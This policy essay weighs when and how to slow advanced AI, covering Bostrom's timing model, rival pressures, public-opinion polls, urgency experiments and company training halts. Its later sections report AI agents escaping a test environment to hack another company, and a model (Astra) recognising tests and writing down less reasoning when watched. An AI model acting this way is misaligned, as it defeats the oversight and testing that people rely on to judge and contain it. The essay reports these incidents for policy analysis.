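On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI that depend on safeguards rather than dates. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

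AI would stay at each level until the safeguards for that level were ready, whether that took six months or six years. In principle, nobody would need a forecast, because more capable AI couldn't arrive before people had prepared for it. In practice, companies would have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard and how to tell when a model has reached the limit.

For the second of these, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

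perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain to the model as the result of a fair coin flip. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of 0.76, which is a perplexity of about 2.14, and Pachocki expects the next big changes near a loss of 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2.01. A limit based on this measure would therefore have to be very precise.

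Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures on the same measure and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's history supports his first objection, since a limit on loss would have barely slowed its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

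A company could game a measure based on perplexity by leaving some kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching the same skills later. The base model would then look weaker than the finished product. If perplexity were the only measure, it would be easy to satisfy while capabilities kept rising. It might still be useful as one of several measures, since a company can calculate it before a model finishes training.

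### The cost of waiting

All of these proposals would delay benefits as well as harms. Amodei, who favours a slowdown, illustrates the harm of delay with the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres the case against long delays on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it by a year would mean losing a large share of those lives. New treatments would still need time for trials and manufacturing, but a later start would delay those steps too. Delay would do the most harm to people who are old or ill, and people living in poverty would also wait longer for relief.

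Waiting is also risky. Pandemics, wars and the misuse of weaker AI threaten people now, and a pause prolongs the time they face these dangers without the help a well-aligned superintelligence could provide.

Pauses can also go wrong. If one comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse another when they need it. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that a later government could abuse. Bostrom also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause. If the effective computing power available to developers doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much after five years, and AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, giving people no chance to get used to the models in between.

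These objections apply much more strongly to a long worldwide ban than to a 90-day waiting period. Plan A addresses some of them by letting AI reach the level of top human experts and spreading its benefits during the delay. But whoever enforces the deal could still abuse their power, and a ten-year delay leaves a long time for that to happen.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, tried to calculate how long it is worth waiting before building it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding when to have surgery. The operation might kill the patient, and a better surgeon may be available later, but the patient could die while waiting.

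His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only alternative is never to build it, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

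People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, so Bostrom adds time to the model. Let *p* be the risk if they launched today and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a yearly rate of *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[*p* × (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the answer is zero or less, the model recommends launching at once. In effect, people should keep waiting for as long as another year of safety work improves their chances of surviving the launch by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost them. The formula gives these delays:

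| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

With an initial risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety hardly improves, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done.

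Even the best length of delay may leave a great deal of risk. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, whether it started at 20 percent or 50 percent.

The delay also moves when the other assumptions change. With an initial risk of 50 percent, of which safety work removes a tenth each year, the results are as follows:

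| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.4 years |
| People value each future year 3 percent less than the one before | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| No discounting, and success gives 60 years of life instead of 1,400 | 19.5 years |

The last row shows how much of the urgency comes from the prospect of extremely long lives. In this case, anyone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing should be willing to wait about twice as long.

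Bostrom's most important assumption is that only the interests of people who already exist count, which is called a person-affecting view. In extinction, these people lose an average of 40 years of life each, and the loss of all later generations is not counted. Someone who cares about those generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count. He left that view out of this analysis, and in the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers.

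Even for people alive today, the simple model's use of averages treats a 90 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of nine people in ten, because the risk can mean, according to a footnote, the expected share of people who die. Both would be acceptable under the model, since the average person would still gain 100 years. Many people who might take such a gamble for themselves would be appalled by a policy of killing most of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

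Bostrom's more detailed model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. The best strategy in the model is often to move quickly until that point and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Amodei's remark about bacteria rests on a similar idea, that researchers learn more from models that can misbehave.

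This advice conflicts with Lifland's call to pause as soon as possible. It works only if developers can contain a very capable system while they study it, and are willing to stop when their goal is within reach. Agents have already broken out of test environments, which is a good reason to slow down before reaching the most dangerous stage.

### Rivals who don't stop

A developer that slows down alone can delay advanced AI only by the length of its lead. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for six. The competitor catches up after four months, so the world gains four months at most, and the first company no longer decides what precautions to take. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself. But he notes that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

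Commercial pressure discourages even a short pause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

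Governments face the same problem. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. Chinese officials can make the same argument for China, and each country's determination to stay ahead gives the other a reason to hurry. So far neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

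Verification could change these incentives, since a country that can see its rival has stopped loses less by stopping too. But governments need time to build a system for tracking chips and inspecting data centres, so they have to start well before they want the slowdown to begin.

### Extra time that people waste

A delay helps only if people use it to reduce the risk. After finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

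OpenAI got some security work done during the pause, but it also needed tests that would still work on a model that could recognise them, and nobody could invent those in a few weeks. No rule made the end of the pause depend on the test results, so the testers' doubts didn't extend it.

Anthropic has at least tied its delay to specific work. Constantin reports that it will use the six weeks to improve alignment and protect the next model's weights, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. But Anthropic will judge for itself whether the progress is good enough, so the commitment is weaker than if an outside evaluator decided.

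A good plan for extra time would state in advance what the time must achieve. For example, a laboratory could commit to training its next model only after its monitors had caught 99 percent of the sabotage attempts that an independent team hid in ordinary work. If the monitors had caught only 80 percent by the planned date, the delay would continue.

### When dates still matter

Some campaigners for an indefinite pause think people spend far too much effort refining forecasts. They argue that a good plan works over a wide range of dates, and that a plan that changes with every new model is too fragile. They are right about some plans. For example, a law that lets whistleblowers report dangers is worth passing whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2040.

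In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply similar reasoning to American policy. They are wary of slowing AI because it could bring cures and cheap robotic labour, but they want the government to take "low-regret" steps now. These steps would do little harm if the risks proved overblown, and would make it possible to slow down later if the risks proved real.

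Plans that respond to evidence also depend less on forecasts. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers don't choose a launch date in advance but test a system repeatedly, launching it sooner if it passes and continuing to work on it if it fails. This works only if the tests are informative, and Astra's ability to recognise tests shows why they may not be.

Even a pause fails if negotiators agree on it too late, however sensible its terms. Timing can also determine which of two good plans to choose when people don't have the money or political support for both.

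Suppose an emergency rule takes one year to introduce and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 30 percent, while a treaty takes four years and would cut it by 80 percent. If there is a 90 percent chance of having at least one year and a 50 percent chance of having at least four, the rule reduces the risk by 27 percent on average and the treaty by 40 percent, so negotiators should choose the treaty. If a new forecast lowered the chance of having four years to 40 percent, the treaty would still be better, because it would reduce the risk by 32 percent on average. At 30 percent, the treaty's average reduction would fall to 24 percent, and the emergency rule would be better.

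Most small changes in a forecast don't affect a sensible plan, as the campaigners say, but a large one can reverse it. A large change could decide between Plan A's timetable and an immediate pause. A deal in 2029 might be early enough if superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030 and research were still under control, but it would be too late if automated researchers took over in 2027. If full automation weren't due until 2040, as Erdil's median implies, the world would already have most of the decade that Plan A is meant to gain, and governments would need another reason to enforce a slowdown.

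## Surveys and experiments on public responses to urgency

Voters would have to put up with any slowdown in AI development, and the one in Plan A would last ten years. People who warn about AI often assume that the public would demand action if it knew how little time was left. Polls show that most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. To find out whether people want more action when they expect advanced AI sooner, researchers have to give different people different arrival dates and compare their answers.

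### Whether AI is developing too fast

In a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast. The poll was conducted by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 27 percent of adults chose "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The interviews took place before METR's report on Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they can't show how people reacted to either.

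Other pollsters had asked much the same question earlier in the year. Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing", followed by "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" and "not sure". The table combines the AP-NORC figures with those from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026).

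| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

YouGov's two figures differ by six points, although the polls were only three weeks apart and the questions were similar. Chance and slight changes in wording can evidently move the result that much, so the table shows no clear trend during 2026.

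Pew's "not sure" option also makes its figures hard to compare with AP-NORC's. If Pew had made its unsure respondents choose and none had chosen "too quickly", the split would have been 63 percent to 37, almost the same as AP-NORC's. If they had answered like everybody else, 75 percent would have said "too quickly", and the September figure would look like a sizeable fall. These polls can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

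Over a longer period, Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent by August 2023. It then stayed within two points of that level and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

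Opinion of AI also worsened in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in summer 2023 the same questions about using AI in several kinds of decision. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. Both series suggest that many people turned against AI well before the recent acceleration, though neither proves that ChatGPT caused the change.

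Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. According to Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, close to its 2023 level.

### What "too fast" commits people to

People who say AI is developing too fast may be worried about many different problems. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Fewer people, though still 33 percent, saw a high risk of human extinction. A law on layoffs might therefore satisfy many people who think AI is moving too fast, even if it didn't slow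 AI development.

Polls find larger majorities for slowing AI development when they offer fewer answer choices. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question offered no middle option, and few people oppose being careful. But it also mentioned a drawback of going slowly, and most voters still chose caution.

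Most voters already had the same preference in 2023. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The think tank that commissioned the poll favours caution about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Campaigners choose the wording of their polls, so their results deserve some suspicion, but pollsters who do not campaign on AI have found similar results.

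One poll question comes close to asking whether there is enough time to prepare for AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59 percent of voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly. They may have meant that AI is too fast, that the government is too slow, or that the government would regulate AI badly at any pace. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

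So a politician who proposed slowing AI would start with most voters roughly in favor. The polls are much weaker evidence of how long that support would last if prices rose, a medicine was delayed or news came that a Chinese company had taken the lead, because pollsters didn't ask people to choose between a slowdown and a specific loss.

### Why surveys disagree about when advanced AI will arrive

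In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked Americans when AI would have "general intelligence". The median answer was two years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes conducted a year later. According to its abstract, respondents projected artificial general intelligence "beyond 20 years". Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in how the researchers summarised the answers, though Swedes may also be more sceptical than Americans.

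The Swedish researchers asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people. That is a demanding standard, since it includes plumbing and nursing. "General intelligence" is vaguer, and someone who has just had a fluent conversation with a chatbot might think the chatbot nearly has it. The same American surveys found a median estimate of five years for human-level AI, so many respondents must have taken "general intelligence" to mean something below human level.

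Experts are just as sensitive to wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later.

The phrase "beyond 20 years" is also a poor summary of the Swedish answers.

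| When AI will do all jobs as well as people | Share of Swedes |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

Only about one in twenty people chose "more than 20 years". The median answer was 11 to 15 years among those who expected such AI at all, but "never" among all respondents. Both medians are accurate, but they give opposite impressions of how urgent the Swedish public thinks AI is.

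The Swedes' answers are also somewhat inconsistent. More of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34 percent) than expected AI that could do every job as well as a person (28 percent). Some may have thought that a superintelligence could take over without being able to do manual jobs such as plumbing. Others probably hadn't thought about it before the survey. Three quarters of the people invited did not complete it.

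Surveys like these are therefore weak evidence of how much time the public thinks is left. An American who answered "two years" in 2023 was not necessarily making the same forecast as Kokotajlo, and probably wasn't planning around that answer.

### Telling people an earlier date

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether earlier dates for advanced AI change people's views. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a text saying that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 and threaten jobs. Each text described how advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The fourth group, the control, got no timeline.

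Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies.

According to the abstract of the article in *The Journal of Politics*, given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read any timeline, the combined group was more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

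UC Merced's press account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing. It says near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down it says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. That is the reverse of what one would expect if a nearer date caused the anxiety. The published paper's abstract reports a rise in concern only for the three texts together. These results suggest that hearing about automation worried people a little and that moving the date closer had no measurable further effect.

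The experiment was big enough to rule out large effects, but it could easily have missed small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two of them had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Combining the three groups that read texts and comparing them with the fourth lowers that difference to about 0.13.

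Readers may also have doubted the dates. According to the press account, the 2060 forecast might have worried people more because it seemed more credible. If believing the 2026 date raised a person's worry by 0.4 standard deviations, but only a quarter of readers believed it, the average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Menon and Zhang tested the effect of reading a date in a short text by strangers. People who become convinced of an early date in some other way, perhaps by watching a model do their own work, might react more strongly.

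Their data are now more than two and a half years old, from before coding agents worked well and before this autumn's mathematical results. Those developments might make an early date more believable now, but 2026 is almost over without the mass layoffs that such a message might lead people to expect, which could make it less believable. The texts also concerned jobs, and people unmoved by a forecast of unemployment might respond differently to one about an AI takeover. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that dates never matter.

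### Making a distant risk feel close

Giving a date is one way to make a risk feel near. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried another, having people write about a risk as if it had already affected their own lives. They built a system of AI agents that asks for some personal details and then writes the start of a story about the participant. As the participant continues the story, the system suggests short pieces of text, which the participant can accept or ignore. The writing takes about six or seven minutes.

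The first experiment had 1,007 participants, all American adults. One group used the system to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to scientific training grants. Another read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, to control for any effect of writing with AI on people's answers. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same three-group design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

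The participants then said how close the issue felt and what they thought about policy. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Subject | Against the expert-written story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Feeling of closeness | Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
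| Policy attitudes | Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.38 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 65 percent of those who read the expert's version. The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite security a good deal while hardly changing attitudes to science funding.

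Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's opinions on science funding were more settled. That subject had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. People who said they knew little about it did change their attitudes, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. The researchers didn't control how settled anyone's opinion was, so other differences between the two experiments could be responsible.

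AI is probably more like science funding than satellite security in this respect, because it has been in the news constantly and polls suggest that many people had formed a view of it by 2023. Personal stories about AI might therefore make its dangers vivid without changing many votes. They might have more effect on opinions about little-known questions, such as whether a company may use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has tested it.

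Some participants found the scenarios exaggerated. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Others focused on their own predicament instead of the policy. In about one in six complaints about the satellite scenario, people said the story never explained how an attack had caused the disruption or how better security could prevent it.

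The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. They also changed several things at once, including the personal details and the writing, but did not vary when the risk was expected to arrive. The results show that people can come to feel closer to a risk, and sometimes care more about policy, without being told that the risk will arrive sooner. The method would work equally well for frightening people about a risk that didn't exist.

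### Deadlines and emergencies in climate research

Climate campaigners have been using deadlines for much longer. After a United Nations report in 2018, many said the world had twelve years left to act. The effect of such a widely known slogan is hard to isolate, but researchers can impose a deadline in a laboratory game and record what people do.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each risk level.

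Paying a fair share cost €20 and left a player with €20. At a 90 percent risk, a player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep only €4 on average, so meeting the target was worthwhile. Even so, only half of those groups met the target. One group in ten succeeded when the risk was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. All the groups faced the same known deadline, so the level of risk made the difference. Even a high risk often wasn't enough, because each player hoped the others would pay.

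Groups also cooperate much more when they know exactly what they have to achieve. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had groups play a similar game in which they could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough. Groups nearly always cooperated when they knew the required amount, and they still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. But cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they needed to contribute, because each player could hope that a smaller effort would be enough.

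This is discouraging for AI, where nobody knows how much safety research is enough. It also supports proposals that define the required work precisely, since a laboratory can hardly commit to do its share of an unknown amount of work. But the players had only a few tens of euros at stake and no shareholders, voters or armies to consider, so the games are better evidence about why cooperation fails than about how often it would fail between the United States and China.

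Ordinary messages about climate change have had smaller effects. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel less distant strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3 percent. Making people feel bad about it raised their willingness to share information by 12.1 percent. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced the number of trees they earned. Tiredness may account for part of that drop, because some interventions took effort.

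Stronger words don't seem to help much either. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed Americans news that called the problem a "crisis", an "emergency" or simply "climate change". The choice of term made almost no difference to readers' engagement, and they found news about an "emergency" slightly less credible. AI is newer to most people than climate change, so their views may still be easier to shift. Still, these results fit Menon and Zhang's well enough that campaigners shouldn't count on the word "emergency" or an early date alone to change minds.

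### Fear with and without something to do

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying. Health researchers have spent decades studying people who feel similarly powerless against a threat, and have found that a frightening message works better when it comes with a practical action.

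In the classic experiment, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation Upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Yale students leaflets urging them to get a tetanus vaccination. Some leaflets were much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and were asked to work out when they could go. About 28 percent of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of the others.

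The more frightening leaflet made students more worried and more inclined to say they would get the vaccine, but it didn't lead more of them to go to the health centre. Another group received the practical instructions without any frightening material, and none of them went. It seems that the students needed both some fear and practical instructions, and that extra fear added little. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

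*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was about 0.43 when the message told people they could do something effective about the threat and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired.

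Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were less positive in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured what people did. In the very few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. The two reviews disagree about whether fear alone works, but both find that it works better when people have a way to respond.

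This applies only partly to AI. A tetanus shot protects the student who gets it, whatever anyone else does, but someone who writes to a senator about AI has barely changed the risk and probably knows it. The closest equivalent to a vaccination is an action that people can complete themselves and see working, such as replacing a default password after a warning about AI-assisted attacks. A practical instruction might matter more for officials and company directors, who can change a policy or stop a training run, than for most voters, but none of these studies tested such people.

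Doctors also know what people should do about tetanus, so a warning about it can include reliable instructions. A warning that advanced AI may arrive in 2027 can't include equally reliable ones while researchers still disagree about whether to pause now or wait until the models are more capable.

### Choosing what is urgent over what matters

Short deadlines do get people to act when the task is small and obvious. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave students a voucher for cake and a drink at a local pastry shop. Of the students with three weeks to use it, 31 percent did, compared with 6 percent of those with two months, although people had expected the longer deadline to make using it easier. Menon and Zhang's participants had nothing comparable to use before their dates passed.

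Deadlines can also lead people to choose the wrong task. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between tasks that differed in pay and in how soon the offer would expire. The better-paid task was no harder, and participants had plenty of time to do either one. They were still more likely to choose the worse-paid task when its offer was about to expire, as if the deadline itself made the task attractive.

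People who thought of themselves as busy were more prone to put urgency ahead of payoff. The effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to the payoffs at the moment of choice. This remedy is easy to use, since anyone can ask what a task will achieve before asking when it is due.

The same thing could happen in AI policy. Suppose an official has a week to either comment on a newly released model or draft the rules for an inspectorate. The comment will be useless after Friday, while the rules have no deadline. If companies release models every few weeks and she comments on each one, she will never draft the rules.

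But the participants in these experiments were choosing between short tasks for small rewards, and most had no colleagues to correct them. An agency's managers and budgets may protect slow work, or may make the problem worse if the managers have their own deadlines. Some urgent tasks are also important. A security team is right to delay its long-term plan while it repairs a flaw that hackers are already using. The actions of companies and governments under time pressure this year are better evidence about institutions than laboratory choices between small payments.

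### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment on AI or any similar risk seems to have asked one group "how much time do we have?" and another "what would a good outcome require?", then compared their plans. None of the studies discussed here did. Menon and Zhang varied the date but gave nobody a list of what needed doing. Ashkinaze and colleagues varied how personal the risk felt. The fear experiments came a little closer by adding a practical step to a warning, but the researchers had always chosen the step in advance.

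The closest evidence is about personal planning. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (2017), Park, Lu and Hedgcock asked students to plan for goals such as an exam. Some listed the steps from the present onwards, and others started from the goal and worked back. Those who planned backward were more motivated, felt less time pressure and performed better when working towards the goal. They also said they had a clearer idea of what they had to do, mainly when the goal was complicated.

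In four experiments reported in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016), people who planned a task backward from its end predicted later completion dates than those who planned forward. Their predictions were also more accurate in the one experiment that measured accuracy. Planning backward seemed to make them notice obstacles and interruptions. If policymakers respond the same way, it would give them longer and more realistic estimates of the time required, and they might discover sooner that they don't have enough.

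But everyone in these studies understood their goal. A student knows what passing an exam means and can find out which chapters it covers, whereas people disagree about what a good outcome from AI would be, and researchers don't know all the steps for reaching one. Both groups of students also had a deadline, so the experiments compared two ways of planning for a date and didn't include a group that ignored it.

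People who work on AI already tend to argue about speed. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identify three main debates about AI, and the one about morality centres on whether to slow down or speed up. Many of the professionals struggled just to keep up with new information. The interviews suggest that people rarely raise the question of requirements on their own, but can't show what would happen if people argued about requirements instead of speed.

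An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether a sense of urgency changes which policies people support, and whether thinking about a good outcome changes their answers. Researchers could tell one group that superhuman AI researchers may exist by 2027, ask a second to describe a good outcome and list what it would take, have a third do both, and have a fourth do neither. All four groups would then say what the government should do. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups would require about 1,600 people in each. The researchers would learn most by giving participants a fixed budget to divide between quick measures and slow ones, because people who only rate each policy can support all of them.

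## What companies, researchers, governments and individuals have done

In 2026, AI companies had to decide whether to interrupt important training, some of their staff had to decide whether to quit, and politicians had to take sides in public. These decisions are better evidence than surveys of how people behave when they think time is short, because telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice. But they are less useful than surveys for explaining why people acted as they did, because so much else was happening at the time.

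### OpenAI's two training halts

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its models used to run code during training, and later restored it with tight restrictions. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

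OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate code written by models more strictly and cut more of it off from the internet. It also extended monitoring from only the work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are supposed to stop a run if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and OpenAI will need that extra computing power long after the two weeks.

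Urgency was only one reason for the halt. OpenAI had already committed in its safety policy to pausing development if a model became dangerous enough at hacking, and on 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. But the shutdown had begun 18 days earlier, so the hack was probably the main trigger. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that one incident. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the hack had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely.

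OpenAI's figures suggest that restricting one model slows a company less than it appears to. After 7 August, staff could run Astra only in more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

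Researchers had evidently found other uses for the chips. The figures cover only one week, and work on weaker models may have advanced the frontier less. Still, if the aim is to gain time, they are a good reason to limit the total computing power a company uses for research, as Lifland's group prefers.

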